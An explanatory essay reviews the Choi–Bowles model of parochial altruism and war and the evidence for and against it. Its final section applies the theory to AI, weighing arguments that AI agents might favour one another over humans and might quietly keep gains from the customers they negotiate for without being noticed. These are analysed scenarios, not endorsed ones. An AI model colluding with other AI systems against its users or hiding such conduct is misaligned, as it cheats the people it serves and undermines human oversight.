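# Parochial altruism and the risk of in-group cooperation among AI agents

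## What parochial altruism is and how the Choi–Bowles model produces it

Parochial altruism is the willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group, combined with hostility to outsiders. A villager who risks death in a raid so that the rest of the village can take over a neighbour's hunting ground is a parochial altruist. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) used a computer simulation to show how altruism and hostility to outsiders could have evolved together among prehistoric foragers, even though either trait alone would have died out. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) points out that the underlying idea goes back to Charles Darwin. He argued that tribes with many "courageous, sympathetic and faithful members" would spread and defeat other tribes (quoted in Bowles, 2012, *Warriors, Levelers, and the Role of Conflict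 in Human Social Evolution*). Choi and Bowles added an explanation of what causes the wars. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed the idea to ask whether AI agents might side with one another against people, and whether rivalry makes the race to build AI more dangerous.

Altruism, as Choi and Bowles use the term, means helping members of one's group in a way that leaves oneself worse off on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) explains that evolutionary biologists measure gains and losses in expected offspring, so motives do not matter. Someone who helps grudgingly and has fewer children as a result is still an altruist. Biologists disagree about whether helping must reduce the helper's own expected offspring or only leave the helper with fewer than others, a distinction set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism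 and Group Selection*. Altruists in the Choi–Bowles model meet the stricter definition, because they would expect more offspring if they behaved differently.

Parochialism is hostility toward people outside one's own ethnic, racial or other group. The people someone counts as their own are the in-group, and everyone else is the out-group. Parochialism is stronger than in-group favouritism, which is treating insiders better than outsiders, with or without hostility. A person who lends money only to cousins shows favouritism, while a parochial person refuses to deal with outsiders at all and may want to fight them.

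### The puzzle

Both traits seem to put their bearers at a disadvantage. The altruist makes sacrifices to provide benefits that others enjoy without contributing. The parochial person gives up trade, alliances and help in lean seasons, and risks getting killed. Natural selection spreads traits whose bearers leave more offspring, so it ought to remove both.

One possible answer is group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have more of it outlast or outgrow other groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group of altruists may do better than a group of selfish people, even though each altruist does worse than a selfish neighbour. But a selfish newcomer to the altruistic group receives help without giving any, and so has more children than anyone else. In the 1960s the biologists G. C. Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that group selection was too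 weak to overcome this advantage. Mathematical models seemed to support them, and the idea fell into widespread disrepute.

War could make group selection much stronger, because a defeated group can disappear in a single generation. Choi and Bowles let the amount of fighting depend on how many people are parochial, so war and the traits behind it rise and fall together. Earlier models took fighting between groups as given.

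### One generation of the model

Each simulated person carries two genes. One makes the person altruistic or not, and the other makes them parochial or tolerant. That gives four types: parochial altruists, tolerant altruists, parochial nonaltruists and tolerant nonaltruists, of which only the parochial altruists fight.

Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) sets out the program step by step. It begins with 20 groups of 26 people, all of them tolerant nonaltruists, so both altruism and parochialism have to arise by mutation. The 26 are the members of one generation. With the young and the old included, a group would have about 78 people, roughly three bands of foragers. Each generation then runs as follows:

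1. Each group meets another group. The meeting is peaceful or hostile, and some hostile meetings become wars.
2. If there was a war, children of the winning group take the places of the dead.
3. Inside each group, the altruists pay into a public good that all members share.
4. Members have children in proportion to their share of the group's total payoff.
5. The parents die, and a quarter of each group's new generation moves to randomly chosen groups.

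The program repeats this cycle 50,000 times.

A child inherits each gene from either parent with equal probability, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant nonaltruist have children of all four types in equal proportions. Mutation is rare, at a rate of 0.005. Choi and Bowles chose this inheritance rule so that it would not favor the combination of hostility and generosity. If the two traits end up in the same people, selection is the cause.

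### Why both traits lose inside a group

An altruist gives up c = 0.01 to produce a benefit b = 0.02, which all n = 26 members share equally. The altruist's own share is 0.02 / 26, or about 0.0008, so contributing leaves the altruist about 0.0092 worse off, however many others contribute. The group as a whole gains a net 0.01.

Parochialism also lowers a person's payoff, because parochials get none of the gains from peaceful contact between groups. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains g = 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group. If all 26 people in the other group are tolerant, that comes to 0.026, more than twice the payoff an altruist gives up.

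If a group in which half the members are altruists meets peacefully with a group in which half are tolerant, these two interactions yield the following amounts.

| Type | What the person receives | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant nonaltruist | public good + trade | 0.010 + 0.013 = 0.023 |
| Tolerant altruist | public good + trade − cost of contributing | 0.010 + 0.013 − 0.010 = 0.013 |
| Parochial nonaltruist | public good | 0.010 |
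| Parochial altruist | public good − cost of contributing | 0.010 − 0.010 = 0 |

Parochial altruists come last. In a hostile meeting nobody trades, so tolerant people lose their advantage over parochials, but altruists still trail nonaltruists.

A generous group ends up richer than a selfish one, but in this model the extra wealth gives it no advantage, because group size changes only through conquest and wealth only determines who within the group has the children. Choi and Bowles also left out another known way altruism can spread, in which successful groups send out more emigrants. That leaves war as the only way for one group to gain at another's expense. They describe their setting as "quite unfavorable for the evolution of altruism".

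### When groups fight, and who dies

The chance that a meeting between groups i and j turns hostile is 1 − (tolerant share of group i × tolerant share of group j). It is as if one person were picked at random from each group and the meeting stayed peaceful only if both were tolerant. A heavily parochial group can therefore make meetings hostile even when its neighbour is almost entirely tolerant.

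Hostility becomes war with a probability equal to the gap between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, so evenly matched groups rarely fight. Choi and Bowles justify this rule with the observation that human groups, like groups of other primates, tend to avoid costly fights they are unlikely to win. The side with more fighters wins with probability ½ + ½ × the gap. Otherwise the war is a draw, so the weaker side never wins.

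Suppose parochial altruists make up 0.7 of one group and 0.5 of the other, and the tolerant shares are 0.2 and 0.4.

- The chance of hostility is 1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92.
- The gap in fighters is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of war is 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.184.
- If war comes, the stronger group wins with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The other 40% of wars are draws.

In any war, 14% of the fighters on each side die. In this example, that is between two and three people in the stronger group and about two in the weaker one. If the war is a draw, nobody else dies. If the weaker group loses, a share of its survivors also die, fighters and nonfighters alike. That share is 2.5 times the gap, which here is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. About 12 of the 24 survivors therefore die, bringing the group's losses to about 14 of its 26 members. With a gap of 0.4, the share is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so everyone in the losing group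 dies.

Children of randomly chosen couples in the winning group then fill the empty places, which spreads the traits. Before the war, parochials made up 80% of the stronger group and 60% of the weaker one. Only parochial altruists die in battle, so the parochial share of the winning group drops to about 78%. On the losers' land it rises to about 68%, because most residents are now the winners' children. Across both groups, the parochial share rises from 70% to 73%, even though on the winning side the war killed parochials at a higher rate than anyone else.

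Two comparisons help show how much the result depends on this replacement. Lehmann (2011), in *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, built a mathematical model of two similar traits, one that makes a group more likely to attack and one that makes it more likely to win. Selection for both traits was stronger when the winners partly repopulated the defeated group than when they carried off resources and raised more children at home for a generation. Choi and Bowles also tried a variation in which the victorious fighters kill fewer of the losers and have children with the survivors. This favoured parochial altruism even more, since the fighters themselves became the parents.

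### Two stable states

Over the long run, the simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about 85% of people carry the altruistic gene variant and about 85% carry the parochial one. In the peaceful state, both figures are about 15%.

| | Warlike state | Mostly peaceful state |
|---|---|---|
| Most common type | Parochial altruists | Tolerant nonaltruists |
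| Parochial altruists in the population | about 67% | 4% |
| Group meetings that are hostile | about 75% | 24% |

(The 75% is lower than the hostility rule would suggest. If 15% of each group is tolerant, the rule gives 1 − 0.15 × 0.15, or about 98%. Presumably the average takes in many generations in which the population had wandered some way from the 85% mark.)

Holly Arrow's commentary in *Science*, *The Sharp End of Altruism* (2007), calls the dominant types "generous warriors" and "selfish traders". Generous traders do not dominate in any of the model's regimes.

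In a group made up entirely of tolerant altruists, each member nets 0.01 from the public good and trades freely with outsiders. If a nonaltruist replaces one of them, the newcomer trades just as freely and collects about 0.019 from the public good, while each altruist nets about 0.009. Because nonaltruists do better, their descendants take over the group. The group's prosperity does not prevent this, because prosperity does not make the group grow. The group also cannot defend itself, because tolerant altruists do not fight. If a group with 40% parochial altruists beat it in a war, the winners would wipe it out.

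That last point depends on the stipulation that tolerant altruists do not fight. Choi and Bowles explain that nonaltruists stay out of battle because they will not risk death for others, but this reason does not apply to tolerant altruists. It is easy to imagine a person who wishes outsiders no harm but would fight if attacked, and the model leaves such people out. So the finding that altruism needs parochialism to survive partly results from how Choi and Bowles defined a fighter.

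Parochial nonaltruists do badly because they give up trade, make hostility more likely, and add nothing to their group's strength in war.

Parochial altruists survive in the warlike state because the benefits of their fighting go mostly to other parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so the wars that parochial altruists win tend to be against groups with fewer of them. Everyone in the winning group shares the gains, and most of its members are parochial altruists. Peace helps the opposite type in a similar way. Groups that trade with each other usually both have many tolerant members, so the gains from tolerance go mostly to the tolerant.

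In Choi and Bowles's simulations, fighting is altruistic even though the fighter shares in the spoils. A parochial altruist gains personally by making victory more likely, but the added risk of death outweighs that gain by a wide margin. In most states of the population, someone who switched to being a parochial altruist would lose more than the full amount an altruist gives up to contribute to the public good.

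They also say that favouring close relatives plays no part in the result, because the groups are large and people mate and migrate at random. But in a related model by Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, summarised in *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare*, kin selection can lead young men to make sacrifices in war even in large groups whose members are, on average, only distantly related.

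### How much war it takes, and what weakens the effect

In the warlike state, war kills 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the figure that Choi and Bowles take from archaeological and ethnographic estimates. By Arrow's account, war in 10 to 20% of encounters is enough to keep parochial altruism common. Most hostile meetings end in a standoff. Wars are most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40 to 70% of the population, because groups differ most then. Wars become less frequent once nearly every group is well armed, because few groups can find an easy target.

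Shifts between the two states are rare and abrupt. The population may stay in one state for a very long time until chance events in mating, migration, encounters between groups and mutation give a few groups an unusual number of parochial altruists. Those groups defeat weaker neighbours and settle the land with their children, who make further victories more likely. Past a certain point, selection moves the whole population into the other state. This can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. The population can also shift back. Choi and Bowles suggest that such rapid shifts might partly explain how early humans spread from Africa to Australia within 10,000 years, but a simulation can only show that the timing is possible.

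Larger groups and more migration both weaken the effect because they make groups more alike. In a group of 26 people drawn at random from a population that is half parochial altruists, the share of parochial altruists will typically differ from 50% by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 5 in a group of 104. Migration pulls every group toward the average because the migrants come from a common pool.

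Narrowing the gap reduces expected deaths from defeat more than proportionally, because the gap enters the rules several times. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, war becomes half as likely, the death rate among losing-group members who survived the fighting also halves, and the stronger side wins slightly less often. Together, these changes cut expected deaths from defeat to under a quarter of their previous level. Group selection then becomes much weaker, while selection within groups continues as before.

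By contrast, parochial altruism becomes more common as more of the losing side's civilians die. Raising the death rate among fighters at first increases the share of people who die in war, then reduces it, because at very high rates few parochial altruists are left to start wars. Plausible changes to the costs and benefits of altruism make little difference.

### The limits Choi and Bowles set

The genes in the model are hypothetical. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that such genes exist or that they could produce behaviour as complicated as helping others and going to war. They claim only that if people do have an inherited disposition toward war, it could have evolved alongside altruism in this way. Bowles wrote in 2012 that war is neither sufficient nor necessary for altruism to evolve, and that cooperation could have arisen from the need to survive climatic shocks, though he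 doubted that it had.

The model also passes traits only from parents to children. People also learn from friends, teachers and strangers, and Choi and Bowles say the model would have to include this before anyone could use it to draw conclusions about present-day behaviour. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) accordingly distinguish a biological reading of the model, in which genes change over many millennia, from a cultural reading, in which preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations. They report that most scholars now find the biological reading implausible, and they treat the cultural one as still open to test.

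Choi and Bowles saw ample evidence that parochialism "can be readily redirected and even overridden" by teaching, chance exposure and other parts of growing up. The boundaries of the group can also change. Bowles's example is European nationalism, which was itself intolerant but ended hundreds of small enmities between people of neighboring valleys or dialects.

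## Evidence that altruism and hostility evolved together, and evidence against it

Choi and Bowles showed that altruism and hostility to outsiders could have evolved together. To judge whether they did, we need to know how much early foragers fought, whether living people combine the two traits, and whether cooperation within a group can arise without hostility to other groups.

### Was war common enough among early foragers?

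*Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) collects estimates of the share of hunter-gatherer deaths caused by war. Bowles defined war as any event in which several members of one group set out to injure at least one member of another, so a group ambushing one person counts. He examined 34 sources and obtained 23 estimates, 15 from excavated skeletons and 8 from ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of living or recent peoples). Both sets averaged 14%. The skeletal estimates range from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a cemetery in Nubia, and the ethnographic ones from 4% for the Anbara of northern Australia to 30% for the Ache of Paraguay.

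He then calculated how costly altruism could be and still spread. Put compactly, the largest cost is

c* = 4 × d × λ × (F / (1 − F) + 1/n)

Here d is the share of deaths due to war, λ is how strongly extra altruists raise a group's chance of winning, F is how much groups differ genetically, and n is group size. Bowles set λ = 2, F = 0.04 and n = 26 for the Anbara and their neighbours. With d = 0.045, the result for the Anbara is 4 × 0.045 × 2 × 0.080, or about 0.029. Altruism could therefore spread even if it reduced each altruist's offspring by about 3% of the average person's number. Without competition between groups, a reduction of that size would shrink the altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in 150 generations. For the Murngin, who lost 21% of their people to war, altruism could spread despite a reduction of up to 13.3%.

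The calculation's weak point is its value for λ. Bowles sets it at 2, which means that a group with ten percentage points more altruists than its enemy wins 60% of their wars, but he concedes that nobody can estimate the true value for hunter-gatherers. Halving λ would also halve the loss of fitness that altruists can tolerate. The calculation also takes the amount of war as given and has no separate trait for hostility. If it is right, it supports the claim that war favoured altruism, but not that altruism and hostility evolved together.

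Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, described mobile foragers as more peaceful. They took 21 societies from a standard list that anthropologists use to avoid hand-picking cases, read the earliest good ethnographies of each, and classified every lethal event they found. They found 148, almost half of them among one people, the Tiwi of northern Australia.

| | Tiwi | Other 20 societies | All 21 |
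|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal events | 69 | 79 | 148 |
| Personal disputes | 24 (35%) | 50 (63%) | 74 (50%) |
| Disputes between groups | 38 (55%) | 12 (15%) | 50 (34%) |
| Feuds between families, executions, accidents and famine cannibalism | 7 (10%) | 17 (22%) | 24 (16%) |

In ten of the societies, no killing involved more than one killer. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the events were homicides and a minority were war, and that this contradicted Bowles.

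The two results conflict less than they seem, because Bowles counted war deaths as a share of all deaths, while Fry and Söderberg looked only at killings. If 100 people die, 20 of them by violence and 5 of those in war, then war accounts for only a quarter of the killings but 5% of all deaths, a higher share than among the Anbara. The Tiwi are the only people in both data sets. Fry and Söderberg treat them as exceptionally violent, but in Bowles's figures war caused 10% of Tiwi deaths, which is below his average. Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, pointed out that his average would rise if he dropped them.

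The choice of societies also matters. Fry and Söderberg left out settled foragers and those with class distinctions. Bowles included settled foragers because, before farming, people in rich areas probably stayed in one place for at least part of the year. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, likewise question the common assumption that everyone then lived in small, mobile, fairly equal bands. Fry and Söderberg give nine reasons to expect little war in mobile bands, including small groups, no leaders who can order others to fight, and little to plunder. Bowles replied that the same reasons suggest more war among the foragers they excluded. He added that all 21 societies lived under at least the formal authority of a state, which tends to suppress raiding. He also noted that they lived in a far steadier climate than that of the Pleistocene,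 the ice-age epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago.

Fry and Söderberg fairly objected that some of the deaths Bowles counted were killings of indigenous people by ranchers and settlers. Bowles answered that this affected only two of his 23 estimates. Removing them lowers the average share of deaths due to warfare in the ethnographic data from 14% to 11%, which reduces the largest loss of fitness at which altruism could still evolve by about a fifth.

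Glowacki (2024) makes a more damaging criticism in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, after going back to the ethnographies that Fry and Söderberg used. Fry and Söderberg recorded a war death only where the ethnographer gave a definite number of dead, so a people with a well-described tradition of war could still score zero. The Yukaghir of Siberia appear in the data with one lethal event, an act of cannibalism during a famine, but the book about them describes lookouts posted against raids and captured girls shared out among warriors. Glowacki found similar passages on the Kaska and the Micmac of North America and on the Andaman Islanders. He also cites a reanalysis by Hames (2019), which removed unclear cases and put the share of deaths from violence between groups at 50.8%.

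Skeletons could in principle settle the matter, but very few intact ones are older than about 15,000 years. Glowacki cites a review of African finds spanning nearly 200,000 years, most of them teeth and fragments, in which only about a dozen sites were particularly informative. The Nubian cemetery in Bowles's list, Jebel Sahaba, is more than 13,000 years old. When Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined it in 2021, they found injuries, some of them healed, on 41 of 61 people and suggested that repeated raids or ambushes had caused them. At Nataruk in Kenya, ten of twelve intact skeletons from about 10,000 years ago had lethal injuries. A study of 382 skeletons from the Nile Valley found more violent injuries in the earlier, sparser populations than in the later, denser ones, which fits poorly with the view that war began with crowding and settlement. Even good skeletons are limited evidence,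 because many arrow wounds leave no mark on bone and a death in an ambush is hard to distinguish from murder by a neighbour.

People probably raided one another at least occasionally before agriculture. Glowacki concludes that most documented foragers had some war but accepts that a few had none. The dispute continues, and *Robust evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers participated in war* (Glowacki, 2025) is a reply to a further article by Fry. But the theory also requires a high enough rate of killing, sustained over many thousands of years, and the evidence for that is thin. Ten of Bowles's fifteen skeletal samples date from about the last 8,300 years, which is late in human evolution. Bowles also wrote that evidence that war could have spread altruism "does not mean that it did".

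### Do people show the two traits together?

Psychologists were studying in-group favouritism long before anyone modelled parochial altruism. In the minimal-group design, which Henri Tajfel and his colleagues made famous in the early 1970s, an experimenter divides strangers into groups at random or by some trivial criterion, such as which of two painters they prefer. Each participant then divides money or points between two anonymous people, one from each group. Participants gain nothing from the choice, and the groups have no history and nothing to fight over, yet people tend to give more to members of their own group.

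Balliet, Wu and De Dreu pooled similar experiments, with both artificial and real groups, in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014). People cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The gap was 0.42 in games where each person's result depended on what the others did, and about 0.19 where one person gave and the other received. Balliet and his colleagues concluded that the difference came from favouring insiders rather than from treating outsiders worse than strangers.

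This pattern also fits an explanation that doesn't involve war. Yamagishi and Mifune argue in *Parochial Altruism: Does It Explain Modern Human Group Psychology?* (2016) that people favour insiders because they expect insiders to return the favour, or to think well of those who help. Researchers can test this by telling participants that their partner belongs to the same group but doesn't know that they share it. Participants who simply like their own group should still be generous, while those who expect something in return should not, since the partner has no reason to treat them as insiders. Balliet and his colleagues found stronger favouritism when both sides knew each other's group. Some favouritism remains even when no return is possible, so expected reciprocity may not fully explain it, although people may also carry habits from daily life into the laboratory.

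Defenders of parochial altruism most often cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea. In *Parochial Altruism in Humans* (2006), Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr gave one person money to share with a recipient, while an observer watched and could pay to reduce the first person's earnings. The experimenters varied which of two language groups each person came from. Observers spent much more to punish stinginess when the recipient came from their own group. Choi and Bowles add that people gave more to their own group, and that when the recipient was from the observer's group, observers punished a stingy outsider more heavily than a stingy insider.

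Choi and Bowles argue that their model explains this behaviour. Each unit spent on punishment cost its target three units, so punishing an outsider left the punisher's group relatively better off. Bernhard and colleagues, however, called their results puzzling for theories in which altruism spreads because losing groups die out. People in the experiment did pay to protect insiders, but a punisher who was defending a victim could have made the same choice as one who wanted to hurt outsiders.

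*"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) describes a game designed to distinguish the desire to help one's own group from the desire to harm another. Two groups play, and each member can keep their money or put it into one of two pools. The first pool benefits the member's own group. The second benefits the group just as much and also takes money from the other group. Members who want to harm the other group can therefore do so at no extra cost, and those who only want to help their own will choose the first pool. Almost all contributions went into the first pool. When members could talk among themselves beforehand, they gave more to their own group but did not become more willing to hurt the other.

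Later results are less consistent. De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden (2015), in *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals*, ran the same game with 95 people after weakening the self-control of some of them, and parochial altruism appeared mainly in that group. Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, described the overall evidence as mixed. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Böhm's definition of parochial altruism includes people who make sacrifices that benefit insiders but not outsiders, as well as those who harm outsiders. Halevy's players were parochial altruists by that definition, but almost none of them were by the definition in the Choi–Bowles model, which requires hostility.

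Böhm and colleagues found a flaw in the measure of hostility that most earlier researchers had used, which compares what a person gives to insiders with what the same person gives to outsiders. A completely selfish person gives nothing to either and so looks free of prejudice. In five studies with 1,121 people, they measured altruism and parochialism separately. They measured altruism by having participants divide money between themselves and an insider, and parochialism by having them divide money between an insider and an outsider, with nothing for themselves.

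Among 193 supporters of two rival German football clubs, more altruistic people and more parochial people both tended to pay more to benefit their own side at the other's expense. The same was true of 425 American Democrats and Republicans who played Halevy's game. But the two measures, together with age and gender, explained only 12% of the variation in how much the football fans paid, and 4% among the Americans.

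The two traits did not tend to occur in the same people, either. In the German and American samples, more altruistic people were usually less parochial. Across all five studies, 43% of the measurements were of people who were generous to others and treated insiders and outsiders alike, while only 14% were of generous people who mildly favoured insiders. The larger group resembles the tolerant altruist, the type that cannot survive for long in the Choi–Bowles model. A defender can reply that the model describes prehistoric foragers, and that Choi and Bowles expected upbringing to override parochialism. If so, present-day experiments that find altruism and parochialism together cannot count as strong support for the model.

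Böhm and colleagues also tested the model's prediction that conflict raises both altruism and parochialism. The Nyangatom of Ethiopia fight deadly border conflicts with their neighbours. The researchers compared 61 Nyangatom living near the border with 50 living several days' walk inland. More of the border residents had recently been involved in violence (54%, against 16% inland). They were also more altruistic towards other Nyangatom, but no more parochial. In a study of 236 Americans, people were slightly more parochial about whichever pair of groups they saw as most in conflict, but no more altruistic. Neither study found that both traits rose together. The inland Nyangatom may well have felt the conflict as keenly as the border residents, which would hide an effect on parochialism. The American result is harder to fit into the model, because in the model a person is either parochial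 or tolerant towards all other groups, and these Americans were more parochial towards some groups than others.

### Can cooperation within groups evolve without hostility?

Simulations can produce in-group favouritism without any fighting. *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations* (Mouri and Shultz, 2015) builds on earlier models in which simulated individuals carry visible group labels and play a one-off prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate than if both refuse, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. In the earlier models, individuals who cooperate only with their own label never attack outsiders, but they outcompete those who cooperate with everyone because they accept help from generous outsiders and give none back.

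Mouri and Shultz then let neighbours mate, even across group lines, if at least one of them was willing to cooperate with the other. Universal cooperators now came to dominate, provided that the helper lost less than about 40% of what the recipient gained. The result vanished when the researchers removed mating, allowed it only within groups, made it independent of cooperation, or counted children of mixed parentage as members of both parents' groups. Universal cooperation can therefore win, but only under particular conditions, and it depends heavily on the rule that ties mating to cooperation.

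In the models in *Super-additive Cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, 2024), neither repeated interactions between the same individuals nor competition between groups reliably sustained cooperation alone, but the two together sustained it well. Competition alone failed partly because groups quickly became alike, which left few differences for group selection to act on. The strategies that evolved under both mechanisms were often cooperative with insiders and uncooperative with outsiders, and people in an experiment in Papua New Guinea behaved the same way. This supports Choi and Bowles on the importance of rivalry between groups, though groups can compete without killing one another. It also suggests that rivalry is not enough without reciprocity, which their model leaves out.

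Even where groups fight, altruism may not be the reason. In a review of the theory, *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* (2014), Rusch warns that a model's assumptions about war can let fighters benefit directly or make group members close relatives. For instance, if the children of one winning group settle a conquered site, many of the new residents will be related. Self-interest or help for kin could then explain the fighting. Choi and Bowles reject both explanations for their model. Their case against self-interest is stronger than their case against kinship, because they support it by comparing payoffs within the simulations.

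Evidence from other apes is mixed. Chimpanzees raid neighbouring communities, kill their members and sometimes take over their territory. *Intergroup conflict*, a 2022 survey across many species, reviews this evidence and reports that chimpanzees groom one another and share food before such encounters, which strengthens the ties that help them fight together. This is close to what the theory predicts. But *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022) notes rival explanations for human cooperation, including shared care of the young and the need to find food together.

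Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and nobody has reported one group of them killing members of another. *Cooperation Across Social Borders in Bonobos* (Samuni and Surbeck, 2023) documented grooming and food sharing between members of different groups at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Cooperation in a social ape therefore does not require hostility. However, Glowacki reports that 35% of meetings between groups at another site, Lomako, involved physical aggression. At a third site, LuiKotale, large coalitions attacked in 47% of 19 encounters. He also warns against inferring human history from either species, since the last ancestor that humans shared with them lived six to nine million years ago and may have resembled neither.

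The human record also includes much peaceful contact between groups. Glowacki cites evidence that people in southern Africa exchanged eggshell beads over more than 3,000 kilometres, beginning 50,000 years ago. The Andaman Islanders raided one another but also held a ceremony in which enemies wept together, exchanged weapons and gave gifts. Glowacki thinks both war and cooperation between groups probably shaped human evolution. Foragers who could switch between the two depending on the neighbour would fit that history better than people born either parochial or tolerant.

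In-group favouritism is well supported, since it appears in many experiments, even between groups that experimenters have just invented. The claim that hostility must accompany it is much weaker, because people rarely choose to harm outsiders when they can help their own group without doing so. Whether war was the cause remains open, because researchers would need to show that prehistoric groups with more altruists won more of their wars, and nobody has found a way to measure that.

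## How the theory is applied to AI agents, laboratories and states

Writers on AI risk apply the theory of parochial altruism in two ways. Some worry that AI agents (systems built on language models that can take actions and interact with one another) will treat each other as the in-group and humans as outsiders. Others worry that the laboratories and states building AI may risk everyone's safety to beat those they see as rivals.

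The works discussed here owe little directly to Choi and Bowles. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) states the worry about agents in full. It quotes Darwin on self-sacrificing tribes but does not cite the 2007 paper. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) do not cite it either, though the latter cites Rusch's 2014 review. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), a paper on learning agents, cites an earlier article by Bowles on competition between groups. These works share the general idea of group selection with Choi and Bowles, so the details of the 2007 model do not automatically support or refute them.

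### AI agents as the in-group

Put as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. People and companies will copy some AI agents and drop others, so AI agents will face selection.
2. Selection will favour agents that cooperate with one another.
3. Humans will contribute too little for AI agents to gain by including them.
4. Exclusion will harm humans.

Hendrycks calls agents that help other AIs but not humans "selfish", because he judges selfishness by how far an agent's information spreads, including through similar agents. By Choi and Bowles's definition, an agent that made a real sacrifice to help other AIs would be an altruist.

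Selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits lead to more copies than others. AI systems meet these conditions reasonably well, since developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones and keep those that succeed. Hammond and colleagues add that selection happens at two levels. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on some objective, and then developers, customers and regulators decide which models to use, copy or ban.

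People choose which AI agents to use, much as farmers choose which animals to breed, whereas nobody chooses which group survives in the Choi–Bowles model. People can therefore reject agents that side with other AIs against humans. Hendrycks replies that they have less freedom to choose than they seem to. A company that rejects a ruthless but effective agent may lose business to one that accepts it, and people who depend on an agent cannot easily withdraw it. He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development can be seen as natural selection.

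This reply shows that competition constrains developers, but not that it favours agents that side with each other against people. If two agents negotiating a contract quietly kept some of the gains for themselves, their customers would lose money and would switch suppliers if they noticed. Hendrycks expects that customers often would not notice, because people can see an agent's results but not how it got them.

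**Would AIs count as kin?** Hendrycks relies partly on kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it leads its bearers to help relatives who also carry it. Hamilton's rule gives the condition. Selection favours helping when

r > c / b

where r is the relatedness of the helper and the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and b is the benefit to the recipient. Full siblings have a relatedness of ½, so a sacrifice that costs someone one child pays off if it lets a sibling raise more than two extra children. Hendrycks words the rule the wrong way round, requiring the cost-benefit ratio to be greater than relatedness, but his conclusion follows only from the correct version. Humans and AIs have a relatedness of about zero, so kin selection would not favour costly help for humans. Two copies of the same AI might have a relatedness close to 1, and would then help each other whenever the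 benefit exceeded the cost.

Relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the helper's trait, not how similar the two are overall. If every agent ran on the same model, no agent would be more closely related than average to any other, and selection would have no differences to act on. If several models were competing, kin selection could favour copies of one model that help each other against copies of another, which is much narrower than cooperation among all AIs.

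Hendrycks argues that group selection produces kindness within groups and viciousness between them, and that AIs are likely to see one another as part of their group. But selection between groups of AIs would set those groups against each other rather than unite all AIs. For example, an agent working for one bank would have another bank's agents as its main rivals, and its own group might well include the bank's human staff. Hendrycks also notes in an appendix that a selfish agent may do better by competing with dissimilar agents than by colluding with them.

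AI populations also lack the small groups and low migration that made group selection strong in the 2007 model. They can be very large, and agents from different suppliers can mix freely. Developers may train new models on other models' output, which would make groups more alike.

On the other hand, Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of underlying models. Copies of one model would then be very similar to each other and might differ sharply from copies of another. When a company changes supplier, all its copies of the old model disappear at once, much like a defeated group in the Choi–Bowles model. Selection between AI models could therefore be strong. But it would favour the traits that win customers, and there is no particular reason to expect loyalty among AIs to be one of them.

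Agents that resemble each other might cooperate for reasons that have nothing to do with war. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory for why two similar agents might cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse, while an agent that refuses alone gets 5 and leaves its partner with 0. If an agent thinks its partner will make the same choice with probability p, it can expect 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from refusing. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies of one model with the same instructions might easily pass that threshold.

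Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of its partner's. Agents may also favour their group simply because they imitate it. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) attributes their favouritism to conformity with the behaviour they have observed in the group.

Hendrycks suggests that highly capable AIs might see little reason to cooperate with humans, just as humans rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer in return. He adds that groups of AIs with human members would lose to groups without them unless the humans contributed something. The AI safety textbook section *Cooperation* adds that humans may take much longer than AIs to return a favour.

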